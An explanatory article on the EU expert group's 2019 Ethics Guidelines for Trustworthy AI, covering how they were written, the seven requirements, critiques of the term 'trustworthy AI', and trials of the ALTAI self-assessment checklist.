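# The EU Expert Group's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and Their Seven Requirements

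## What are the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, and who wrote them?

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines) are a voluntary code for people and organisations that develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a panel of 52 experts, published them on 8 April 2019. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm and the body that proposes its laws, had appointed the panel ten months earlier. The Guidelines define trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. They start with fundamental rights (those in the EU Treaties, the EU Charter and international human rights law) and derive four ethical principles from them, then seven requirements, and finally a checklist of questions for practitioners.

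The Guidelines are voluntary, but they have stayed relevant longer than most expert reports because the Commission backed the seven requirements on the day of publication and the EU passed a binding law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024. People disagree about how much the Guidelines influenced the Act, and part of the disagreement concerns who sat in the expert group and how the text changed while they wrote it.

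### The mandate

The Commission's AI strategy, published in April 2018, aimed for more investment in AI, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. The expert group's work belongs to the third aim. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smuha says there were too many codes, because Denmark, Finland, the UK and Germany had all started their own work on AI ethics and a company selling across the single market could not tell which principles to follow. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, and the account is sympathetic.

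The group had to write two reports, and the Guidelines were the one for practitioners. The Policy and Investment Recommendations, which followed in June 2019, were for EU institutions and member states, and were the place to address the question of new binding law. Smuha uses this division to answer critics who called the Guidelines toothless, arguing that they should complain to the Commission, which had asked for a non-binding text. That seems right about the group's own responsibility, but it leaves open whether the Commission should have asked for ethics first and law second.

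The group had little time to write the guidelines. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, issued in March 2018, tentatively scheduled a draft for that summer, but the group did not meet until 27 June. It then had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it, while also preparing the second report. Smuha compares this with a Commission group on digital change in the labour market, which also had nine months but only nine members.

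### Legal status and the Commission's response

In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wrote that the text was not an official Commission document and was not binding, and that the group had assumed compliance with existing law. It added that the text was neither a substitute for regulation nor a reason to delay it. The final version has the same standing. It creates no rights or duties, and it states the group's views, which the Commission need not share. Following the Guidelines gives no defence to a company that breaks data protection law.

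In *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a brief for the German think tank cep, Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019) saw no problem with the EU's power to issue the guidelines, because the text is ethical and non-binding. For the same reason, they argued, it does not help developers comply with the law and so adds nothing to legal certainty. They called it a useful first step, but too general to implement directly.

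The European Commission responded on the day of publication with a Communication, a formal policy paper addressed to the European Parliament, the member states' governments and others. *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually cited as COM(2019) 168, welcomes the group's work as "valuable input" for policy-making. In it, the Commission says it supports the seven requirements and encourages developers, suppliers and users to apply them. The Communication repeats that the Guidelines create no new legal obligations, but notes that existing EU rules on safety, privacy, data protection and the environment already cover some of the same issues.

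This was unusual. By Smuha's count, the Commission has around 700 active expert groups, and their reports rarely become the subject of a Communication because every commissioner's cabinet and every department has to agree to one. Smuha adds that the Commission also had a more practical motive. People were bound to ask what status a text by independent experts had, and the Commission used the Communication to answer them in advance. A Communication is not law either, but in the one issued on 8 April the Commission publicly supported the expert group's seven requirements.

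### Who sat in the group

The Commission had planned for "up to 30 members". It chose 52 from nearly 500 applications, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The European AI Alliance is an open online forum that the group was to steer and consult. Some members sat in a personal capacity and had to act independently and in the public interest. Others represented a single organisation or an interest shared by several. The Commission could also add public bodies without a competition.

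The company seats went to firms such as Google, IBM, Airbus, BMW, SAP and Zalando. DigitalEurope, the Brussels association of the large technology firms, also had a seat. The academics included the philosophers Luciano Floridi of Oxford and Thomas Metzinger of Mainz, and Sabine Köszegi, who studies work and organisation at TU Wien. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, sent Ursula Pachl. The digital rights group Access Now, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and a public agency, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, were also members.

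Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, chaired the group. Nozha Boujemaa was vice-chair until 1 February 2019 and coordinated work on the Guidelines. The final text lists Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork as vice-chair. Nine members drafted the text as rapporteurs, among them Metzinger, the AI researcher Virginia Dignum and Urs Bergmann of Zalando.

The best-known count of these seats is in *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta that appeared in English on the website of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making. They found 23 members from companies, or 26 with the lobby associations, compared with four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. AlgorithmWatch itself held a seat until October 2018.

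The count of 26 business representatives looks reliable. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counted 26, though out of 56 members, presumably because it included people who joined or left along the way. The split between companies and associations is less reliable. Klöver and Fanta's numbers allow for at most three lobby associations, but the printed member list has at least five: DigitalEurope, the engineering federation Orgalim, the German industry federation BDI, the European Banking Federation and the European Digital SME Alliance. They must therefore have counted some associations as companies, which does not affect the total.

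The count of four ethicists is probably too low. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* lists Mark Coeckelbergh of Vienna and the legal philosopher Eric Hilgendorf alongside Floridi and Metzinger. Klöver and Fanta themselves call Dignum an ethicist, and Aimee van Wynsberghe of Delft works on the ethics of robots. Five or six would be fairer, but that is still only about a tenth of a group whose first job was to write ethics guidelines. The figure of ten consumer and civil rights organisations is too high. EUobserver found six from civil society and three public agencies, which make only nine even when combined.

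Pachl objected that the group was "too industry-dominated" for its mandate. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that SAP had in effect three voices: its employee Markus Noga, DigitalEurope, and the chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. No academic specialist in data protection had a seat. Thiébaut Weber of the ETUC complained to EUobserver that members did not know the selection criteria, and said the confederation had got in only because an affiliated union gave up its place.

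Weber was mistaken, or at least imprecise, about the criteria. The European Commission had published them in its call, which asked for relevant competence in AI or in fields such as law, ethics, consumer protection and economics, good English, and, for people sitting in a personal capacity, no conflict of interest. Officials also committed to seeking, as far as possible, "a balanced representation of relevant know-how and areas of interest". But they set no number of seats for any interest, so nobody can show that they broke this commitment. A Commission spokesperson later defended the group to EUobserver by citing its range of disciplines and views and its balance of gender and geography. The spokesperson explained the shortage of ethicists by saying that the work "didn't only focus on ethics". None of these points addressed Pachl's complaint about the balance between commercial and public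 interests.

Conflicts of interest are harder to judge, because the declarations of interests are not public. Candidates for a personal seat had to file one, and the Commission's digital department had to assess it. When EUobserver's reporters asked for the declarations, the Commission refused, saying they contained personal data. Using public information, the reporters found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members were affiliated with institutions that had funding ties to large technology companies. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford took money from Google and Microsoft, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both denied that the money had influenced them, and the reporters showed no case in which it did. Outsiders cannot find out whether the members declared such ties or whether anyone in the Commission looked into them.

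Industry held half the seats but did not control the text. The group worked by consensus, with a vote only as a fallback, so, as Smuha argues, no camp could impose its views on the rest. A camp could still block wording, however. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry members threatened to walk out over the term "non-negotiable" for certain uses of AI. Academics did much the same. According to Klöver and Fanta, Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave unless a passage on long-term risks was removed. Every member eventually signed, and no one used the right to attach a dissent, though the Guidelines say in a note at the front that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them.

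### From the draft to the final text

The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and took comments until 1 February 2019. The European Commission counted 511 respondents, including companies, associations, research institutes and individuals. Government representatives from the member states gave their views at a meeting in January. Smuha reports that respondents generally thought the draft was a good start, but that many complained the group had confused ethics with law in places.

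In the draft, trustworthy AI had two components. The first, "ethical purpose", combined respect for fundamental rights, applicable regulation, and core principles and values. The second was technical robustness. A reader could easily conclude that obeying the law was voluntary, like following the principles listed with it. Some critics suspected "ethics washing", the use of voluntary principles to delay or replace binding rules. The group asked a small legal task force to review the text, and the first component became two, so that trustworthy AI now had to be lawful, ethical and robust.

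The draft had five principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability, which roughly means that people can understand what a system is for and how it reaches its decisions. The final version drops beneficence, keeps explicability, and gives the other three plainer names: prevention of harm, respect for human autonomy and fairness. Smuha lists beneficence among the most controversial points in the group and says that disagreement over it often did not divide industry from everyone else. Without beneficence, the principles mostly limit how AI may treat people, and none of them obliges anyone to build something beneficial.

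Ten requirements became seven, mostly by merger. Set side by side, the two lists show one real addition:

| Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
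| Transparency | Transparency |
| Design for all; non-discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No counterpart | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

So some of the concern with doing good came back in as the sixth requirement, at about the time beneficence went out.

Other changes were smaller. Respondents wanted advice for cases where two principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. They found the slogan "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" too narrow, since people in Europe also use systems from elsewhere. Respondents were as divided as the group's members over long-term risks, such as AI that matches human abilities in every area. The members argued about these risks until the last hour of their last meeting, and a footnote records the disagreement.

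The final Guidelines dropped a planned mechanism for organisations to formally endorse them. This attracted little notice, but it may have had the most practical effect of any change from the draft. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had promised details of the mechanism in the final version. The idea went back to the Commission's original call, which had "gathering commitments" on the timetable for early 2019. The Commission instead invited organisations to try out the checklist and send in feedback, which asks much less of a company than a public pledge. As a result, there is no official list of signatories, and firms made no promise under the Guidelines that anyone could later hold them to.

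### Timeline

- **14 June 2018:** The Commission appoints the 52 members, who meet for the first time on 27 June.
- **18 December 2018:** The group publishes its draft and opens the consultation.
- **1 February 2019:** The consultation closes, with over 500 comments according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).
- **March 2019:** The group adopts the revised text and delivers it to the Commission.
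- **8 April 2019:** The group publishes the Guidelines, and the Commission responds with COM(2019) 168.
- **26 June 2019:** The group publishes its Policy and Investment Recommendations, and the pilot of the checklist begins.
- **1 December 2019:** The pilot closes, as recorded in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).
- **17 July 2020:** The group presents the revised checklist, the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

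## What do the guidelines ask of an AI system?

The Guidelines ask that an AI system be lawful, ethical and robust throughout its development and use. A lawful system complies with all the laws that apply to it. An ethical system respects ethical principles and values, including where the law has gaps or is out of date. A robust system does not cause accidental harm, either through technical failure or because it is poorly suited to the setting where people use it. All three are necessary. For instance, a credit-scoring system could be legal and technically sound but still treat applicants in a way that most people would call unfair.

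The group assumes compliance with the law, so it gives guidance only on ethical and robust AI. For the lawful component, it just lists the main sources of law, such as the EU Charter, the General Data Protection Regulation and the anti-discrimination directives. If the three components conflict, the group says only that society should try to align them, which gives developers little practical help.

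### From rights to principles to requirements

Fundamental rights are law, so respecting them is part of being lawful. But the law has gaps, since the Charter binds the EU's institutions but binds member states only when they implement EU law. The group therefore also treats these rights as moral claims, which people have because they are human, whether or not a court would enforce them. As moral claims, the rights support the ethical component, and the group derives its four principles from them.

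Respect for human autonomy means that people who deal with an AI system keep control over their own lives, and that nobody uses the system to coerce, deceive or manipulate them without justification. Prevention of harm covers damage to body, mind and dignity, with particular attention to unequal relationships such as that between employer and worker. Fairness means that benefits and burdens are distributed justly and that people can contest a decision and get redress. Explicability calls for transparent processes and, as far as possible, explanations for the people affected. How much explanation they need depends on the stakes, which the group illustrates by contrasting a poor shopping recommendation with a decision about parole.

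The table shows which Charter articles the group cites for each principle, and which requirements it connects to that principle.

| Principle | Charter rights cited | Connected requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for human autonomy | Dignity and liberty (Articles 1 and 6) | Human agency and oversight |
| Prevention of harm | Physical and mental integrity (Article 3) | Technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; societal and environmental well-being |
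| Fairness | Non-discrimination, solidarity and justice (Article 21 onwards) | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability |
| Explicability | Justice (Article 47, on effective remedies and fair trials) | Transparency |

This derivation is looser than it looks. The group describes most of the connections as "close" or "strong" links, and a reader could not deduce the right-hand column from the middle one. Privacy is the clearest case, because the Charter protects private life and personal data directly in Articles 7 and 8, yet the group derives its privacy requirement from the prevention of harm.

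The philosophers Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, object that lists of this kind give no underlying reason why one property belongs on them and another does not. They cite the expert group's later checklist as an example. This criticism is somewhat unfair to the Guidelines, where fundamental rights supply a reason. But that reason is too general to explain why there should be exactly these seven requirements, and the group itself says the list is not exhaustive.

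### The seven requirements

The group gives all seven requirements equal importance, though it accepts that some matter less in systems that affect no individuals, such as some factory systems. Developers should build the requirements into their design work, and organisations that deploy AI should check that their systems meet them. Users and the wider public should know about the requirements and be able to insist on them.

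The first requirement, human agency and oversight, has three parts: fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. Its most demanding item is a fundamental rights impact assessment, which a system's makers should carry out before development begins if the system could harm people's rights. They should consider whether they can reduce the risks or justify them as necessary in a democratic society. Human agency means that users understand a system well enough to make their own decisions about it and, where possible, to challenge it.

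For oversight, the group distinguishes three arrangements:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group adds that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while they design the system, and they monitor it in operation.
- **Human-in-command:** people oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it at all, or keep the power to override its decisions.

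The group's definitions differ from common usage. It defines human-in-the-loop as a chance to step in at every decision, but DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article on military AI, observes that the term generally conveys just some degree of direct human involvement. The group's definition of human-on-the-loop, by contrast, is weaker than common usage. In *Principles into Practice*, which also deals with military systems, the person on the loop watches the system and can intervene or override it. The group's wording places the intervention in the design cycle and mentions only monitoring once the system is running. Under a literal reading, a company could claim to have a human on the loop even if nobody could stop the machine. The group probably did not intend this, since its checklist includes a question about a stop button, but a developer who reads only the definition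 might not realize that.

The group does not assign any of these arrangements to particular kinds of system. It says that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, but it does not say how much more or how much stricter. A clerk cannot approve each decision by a fraud filter that blocks thousands of payments a minute, so the filter's owner would have to test it more heavily beforehand and control it more tightly afterwards.

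Technical robustness and safety covers resistance to attack, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. Under a fallback plan, a system that runs into problems might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or ask a human operator before it continues. When some errors are unavoidable, the system should also be able to indicate how likely they are.

Under privacy and data governance, the group asks organisations to respect privacy, use good-quality data and control access to it. Privacy covers what a system infers about people as well as the information they provide, because records of behaviour can reveal someone's religion or sexual orientation. Organisations should set out in writing who may see personal data and in what circumstances. They should also test and document their data at every stage, even for systems they bought.

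Transparency consists of traceability, explainability and communication. Developers should document the data and methods behind a decision so that someone can later find out why it went wrong. When a system significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand an explanation suited to their level of expertise. An AI system should never present itself as human. People have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine, and they should have the option of a human instead where fundamental rights require it.

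The fifth requirement (diversity, non-discrimination and fairness) covers avoiding unfair bias, accessibility and universal design, and stakeholder participation. Developers should remove discriminatory bias during data collection where possible, and design for the widest possible range of users, including people with disabilities. The group uses softer language on participation, calling it "advisable" to consult people whom a system may affect, such as workers.

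Societal and environmental well-being is the vaguest of the seven requirements. It covers sustainability, social impact, and society and democracy, and the European Commission includes future generations and other living beings among those who should benefit. An engineer could act directly on only one item, which is to examine the energy and resources a system uses in training and choose less harmful options. The group asks for "careful consideration" of AI's use in elections and political decisions but does not explain what that would involve.

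Accountability includes auditability, the minimisation and reporting of harm, trade-offs, and redress. When a system affects fundamental rights, independent auditors should be able to examine it, although the company need not publish its business secrets. Whistle-blowers, trade unions and other organisations that report concerns should be protected. If a system causes unjust harm, people should have an accessible way to obtain redress.

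### Trade-offs and the case of predictive policing

Because all seven requirements have equal weight, a developer who cannot meet two of them at once needs some way to choose. The group lays down a procedure:

1. Identify the interests and values that the system affects.
2. Where they conflict, acknowledge the trade-off openly and evaluate the risk it poses to ethical principles, including fundamental rights.
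3. Give reasons for the decision and document it.
4. Make the decision-maker answerable for how the trade-off was made.
5. Keep reviewing the decision, and change the system if necessary.

If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the developer should not go ahead with the system in that form.

The group's example of a conflict is predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast crime. It may prevent harm by reducing crime, but the surveillance involved can restrict liberty and privacy. Suppose a company is building software that tells officers which streets to patrol. The software affects likely burglary victims, the people who live on those streets, and the police. More patrols mean more stops of innocent people, and if the software relies on arrest records that reflect where officers used to go, it will keep sending them back. The company can easily list these interests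 and risks and name a responsible manager, but it still has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

Elsewhere, the Guidelines describe certain rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so nobody may balance them against anything else. The overall benefits of a system should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals. Practitioners should also prefer the means that does least damage to rights. This last test would stop the company from adding phone-location data if burglary records alone predicted just as well.

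But the company can't use these criteria to work out how large a fall in burglary would justify how many extra stops, because the group sets no threshold and gives no common measure for the two. Even if dignity is absolute, the company still has to decide when surveillance becomes an affront to it. It was also unclear, when the Guidelines appeared, whether predictive policing reduced crime at all. *Artificial intelligence and predictive policing*, a recommendation paper from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), accepts the technology on condition that its use complies with human rights, with attention to transparency, accountability and bias. A civil liberties group could go through the same five steps and reject the technology, and both organisations could say that they had followed the Guidelines.

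So the procedure mostly does not tell a developer when a trade-off is unacceptable. The group partly admits this, writing that there is no fixed solution to tensions between principles and that practitioners cannot be expected to find the right answer from the principles alone. It nevertheless holds them accountable for the answer. It also calls for methods of "accountable deliberation" without describing any, and the company that profits from the system still judges whether its own trade-offs are acceptable. The written record is useful, though, because an independent auditor could use it to check what the company knew and whether its reasons are sound.

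Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, describes a harder case. A company has the most accurate algorithm for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, but it wants to keep the algorithm's features secret and would not develop it if it had to disclose them. No equally accurate alternative is more transparent, so a court must give up either accuracy or transparency. The Guidelines offer a partial solution, since auditors could examine the features in confidence. That would help to catch a biased algorithm, but it would not give an offender the explanation needed to contest a particular score.

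### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger, although one of the rapporteurs, rejected the Guidelines' central term within days of publication. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the German newspaper Tagesspiegel, Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. The objection reflects a practical worry that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI will behave unethically more effectively.

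The group had anticipated the conceptual point in its glossary, where it concedes that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines. It says the important thing is being able to trust that systems are lawful, ethical and robust, and to trust all the people and processes involved in a system's life cycle. That comes close to accepting Metzinger's premise, because trusting that a bridge is sound is different from trusting it as one trusts a friend. But the group is inconsistent, since its introduction also refers to the trustworthiness of the AI system itself.

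Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, disputes that claim, though he does not object to trusting the people and organisations behind AI. Ryan argues that trusting someone means being confident that they will perform, depending on their goodwill or sense of obligation, and being open to betrayal. If a lift breaks down or a dog tears up the sofa, the owner is disappointed but not betrayed. Ryan concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, because it has no feelings that could move it to honour someone's trust and cannot bear responsibility if it fails.

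Ryan also considers the objection that people can trust a mixed system of humans and machines, and responds with the example of eBay. Users trust the company and its staff to deal with fraud, but only rely on the website and its algorithms. Ryan argues that treating the two as the same lets developers shift the blame for harm onto their product.

Simion and Kelp think such accounts define trustworthiness too narrowly by modelling it on human psychology. On their view, something is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its function. That function depends partly on what the designer intended and partly on the benefits that have kept people using things of that kind. If the two conflict, the second takes priority. A cancer-detection system that misses simple tumours is therefore untrustworthy even if its designer built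 it that way, because such systems exist to find tumours.

This account explains why people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, but it fits the Guidelines poorly. Simion and Kelp conclude that a credit-scoring system has to be explainable, but that a diagnostic system often need not be explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. The expert group, by contrast, wants an explanation available whenever a system significantly affects someone's life. Simion and Kelp's account also seems to count Metzinger's bad case as trustworthy, since a system that reliably tracked a government's critics would be doing what kept it in use. Song replies in *Network of AI and trustworthy* that trustworthiness does require goodwill.

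Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) offer a better defence of the Guidelines in *Keep trusting!*. They agree that today's AI has no motives or goodwill, but treat trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a shared core. They would use "trustworthy AI" for the ethically relevant, value-laden side of how people design and use a system, which a purely technical measure of reliability leaves out. This is a problem for Ryan's position, because a hiring program can reliably discriminate against women, and most of the seven requirements exist to catch such failures.

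Ryan's concern about blame remains, though. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, reviews the case against the term and expects people to keep using it, at the risk of attributing responsibility to machines that cannot bear it. Little in the Guidelines supports attributing responsibility this way, because the duties in all seven requirements fall on the people who build, deploy and oversee the system.

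## How is a system checked against the seven requirements, and does the checklist work?

The expert group wrote a checklist of questions that organisations can answer to check their own systems against the seven requirements. The first version, the pilot assessment list, is the third chapter of the Guidelines. The revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), followed in July 2020. Researchers who have tried ALTAI mostly found it useful for getting colleagues to discuss risks, but it is a poor measure of how trustworthy a system is.

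### The pilot list and its trial in 2019

The pilot list groups its questions under the seven requirements. Many are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developers provided a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. Others are open-ended, such as who the "human in control" is and when that person can intervene. The group set no pass mark and wrote in the Guidelines that trustworthy AI is not about ticking boxes.

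The group also suggested how to divide the work. Developers and project managers would use the list day to day and record the results. Quality assurance staff would check those results and report problems to a higher level, and the legal or compliance department would monitor how the company used the list. Procurement staff would apply it to products the company bought. Top management and the board would deal with critical concerns. This division suits a large company better than a start-up, where one person might write the code, check the answers and approve the product.

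The pilot lasted just over five months. More than 300 organisations had expressed interest by the time it opened, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019), and more than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Participants could fill in an online survey, give an in-depth interview or share good practice through the European AI Alliance. The survey had separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical people, and the group held fifty interviews with selected companies, according to ALTAI's introduction, which DataEthics.eu reproduced in *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*.

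In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI sorted the feedback under four headings: how practical the list was, what it asked, how it was organised, and how it fitted with the rules and good practice that companies already followed. The summary doesn't include how many participants raised each one, but the group's changes suggest what the complaints were. It shortened the list, made the wording plainer and more consistent, removed overlaps, and used fewer adjectives that readers could interpret differently. It also let users skip questions that their earlier answers had made irrelevant, and separated legal obligations from recommendations.

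Some of these repairs were incomplete. Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, still counted more than a hundred questions in the final version. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, found that most of the accountability questions overlapped with those on safety or transparency.

### ALTAI and its web tool

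An organisation should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before starting ALTAI. In *Fundamental Rights*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI suggests questions for this assessment on discrimination, children, privacy, and freedom of expression and assembly. ALTAI has seven sections, one for each requirement. Organisations may choose the parts relevant to their system or add their own questions.

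The checklist is for organisations that develop, deploy, buy or use AI. The High-Level Expert Group's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends that a mixed team fill it in, including developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, procurement officers and the front-line staff who will work with the system.

ALTAI is available as a document and as a prototype web tool. Barry O'Sullivan, the expert group's vice-chair, developed the tool with a team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork. Users describe their system, answer questions about it and rate their own compliance with each requirement. The tool then returns recommendations and a spider diagram, which has one axis per requirement and shows higher scores further from the centre. In *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) point out that users cannot see how much each answer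 contributes to the scores, or what the tool does with written answers.

The diagram is not a certificate, since nobody outside the organisation checks the answers. The results are confidential to the user, and a customer who does see the diagram must trust the company's answers. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements, and it accepts no liability for losses from relying on the results. ALTAI does not prove legal compliance either, so a company with a perfect diagram could still be breaking discrimination law.

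### An invented example: ranking CVs

In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs at a company that uses AI to rank CVs. The tool shortlists 30 of the men and 18 of the women, so the women's selection rate (18%) is 0.6 times the men's (30%).

In the rights assessment, the company has to consider whether the system might discriminate by sex, and whether it has processes to test for bias and correct it. The truthful answer to the first question is yes. But Radclyffe and colleagues note that the rights assessment does not affect the ALTAI score, so this answer does not change the diagram.

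For the human oversight requirement, the company states what kind of oversight it has and whether it guards against over-reliance on the system. It answers "human-in-the-loop", because a recruiter makes the final choice. But the recruiter reads only the 48 shortlisted CVs, and nobody looks at the other 152, including 82 from women. A team would probably notice this if it discussed over-reliance carefully, but not if it hurried through the checklist.

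The questions on bias cover how the company defines fairness, whether it considered other definitions, whether it consulted the people affected, and whether it has a metric to test the definition. If the company chose equal selection rates for men and women, it would then have to decide how far from equal is acceptable. The tool would fail with a minimum ratio of 0.8, which would require at least 24 women on the shortlist, but would pass with a minimum of 0.5.

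Alternatively, the company could define fairness as an equal chance for equally qualified people. Suppose it judges 50 of the men and 30 of the women to be qualified, and everyone on the shortlist is among them. The tool has picked 60% of both the qualified men and the qualified women, a ratio of 1. Whether that is fair depends on how the company judged who was qualified. If it counted unbroken employment as a qualification, for instance, it would have marked down women who took time off to raise children.

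ALTAI prompts the company to choose a fairness definition and a metric, but the group does not say which ratio is acceptable. The company could give the same truthful answers to all the fairness questions with either definition and any threshold. Borg and colleagues call the lack of suggested definitions a major issue. They had to write their own for their trial on a car's braking system. They defined fairness roughly as the absence of unwanted bias that systematically favours privileged groups, which also contains no number.

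The last relevant question is whether the company has provided a way to obtain redress. The company answers yes because it has an email address for complaints, but a rejected applicant who has never seen the selection rates has little reason to use it.

The expert group can reasonably reply that it never meant ALTAI to settle such issues. According to ALTAI's introduction, its questions are "aimed at encouraging thoughtful reflection" that leads to appropriate action. By that standard, the list has worked if someone at the company calculates the ratio for the first time and asks why it is so low. The benefit therefore depends on the company wanting to know, because a company that knows the ratio is 0.6 and is content with it can complete ALTAI without changing anything.

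### What happened in the trials

Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when its radar and camera detect a pedestrian ahead. They imagined that a supplier was developing it. Two students drafted the answers, two researchers revised them with ethics in mind, and four people from industry reviewed the result. Most of the list was applicable, and the team thought existing car safety and security standards would cover much of the technical part.

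The team set aside the questions on accessibility and communication because the carmaker, not the supplier, designs what the driver sees. It set aside redress because the driver remains responsible for the car, and the whole requirement on societal and environmental well-being because the issues were too broad for a supplier. Some of these exclusions seem hasty. One planned version of SMIRK would retrain its neural network every night in each car, and the supplier's engineers could limit the energy this uses. The team also identified braking for no reason as the main hazard, and if this caused a rear-end collision, someone might well want redress. Such exclusions are easy to make because ALTAI lets the people who answer the questions decide which ones apply.

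The SMIRK trial also shows that the group's weak definition of human-on-the-loop matters in practice. The team classed SMIRK as human-on-the-loop even though the driver does not approve its braking decisions and there is no procedure for aborting one. Instead, the team relied on training the supplier's developers in oversight. This arrangement may be sensible for a system that has to act within a few seconds, but most people would not expect it from the label.

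Stahl and Leach (2022), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, ran a much larger trial in the Human Brain Project, an EU-funded programme with more than 500 researchers. Ethics reviewers had told the project to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. Stahl and Leach turned ALTAI into an online survey, with some additions, and analysed 115 responses. Of these, 75 came from people who did not work with AI, and 26 from people who did but judged that their system was not "significant", meaning it was not designed to interact with people in ways that might affect them or society. That left 14 people to answer the ethical questions.

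Four of the 14 thought their system could affect human agency, and eight thought it could do damage if it failed or someone misused it. When they described their safeguards, several cited what other people would do. One wrote that clinicians would make the final decision, and another that any problem would depend on how users applied the platform. Stahl and Leach concluded that such assessments can help identify and address ethical problems, but work best alongside other measures. The screening was a weakness because people who had not thought about their system's effects could skip the questions meant to prompt that thinking.

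A health example shows that a system can be judged to meet a requirement on little evidence. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) assesses a system that reads X-ray images and explains its predictions. The paper judges the interface "fully consistent" with human agency and oversight because it clearly tells users that AI is at work. That answers one question in the checklist's section on this requirement, but it does not show that doctors can resist a wrong prediction. The radiologists and other specialists who tried the system reported fairly low trust in it.

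### Can ALTAI produce a meaningful score?

The best evidence on this comes from Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026), in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*. They studied a product recommender on a Norwegian platform for second-hand goods. The platform had bought the recommender from another company. Each of the three researchers assessed it separately with the web tool, and two senior employees of the platform completed a fourth assessment together. The approximate scores for two of the requirements were:

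| Requirement | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0 | 3 | Below 1 | 1 to 1.5 |

The platform's staff gave it the highest score for transparency, although they could not answer several questions about how the recommender worked. They were probably not just flattering the platform, since they scored it low on most of the other requirements. The tool has no "don't know" option, so everyone had to guess when they lacked information. The assessors also had different expertise and read the questions differently, and the study cannot separate these causes. It covers only one system, but the researchers had practised on one section together beforehand, so teams without that preparation might disagree even more.

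Tokas and colleagues advise people to treat the diagram as an aid to discussion. The expert group's own defence is similar, and it is fairly convincing here, because assessors who disagree this much about transparency have something worth discussing. But it does not explain why the tool produces scores. Radclyffe and colleagues consider the numerical result one of ALTAI's strengths, and want companies to be able to compare themselves with their peers, as they can with credit ratings. If scores for a single system range from 0 to 4, such a comparison would largely reflect who filled in the form.

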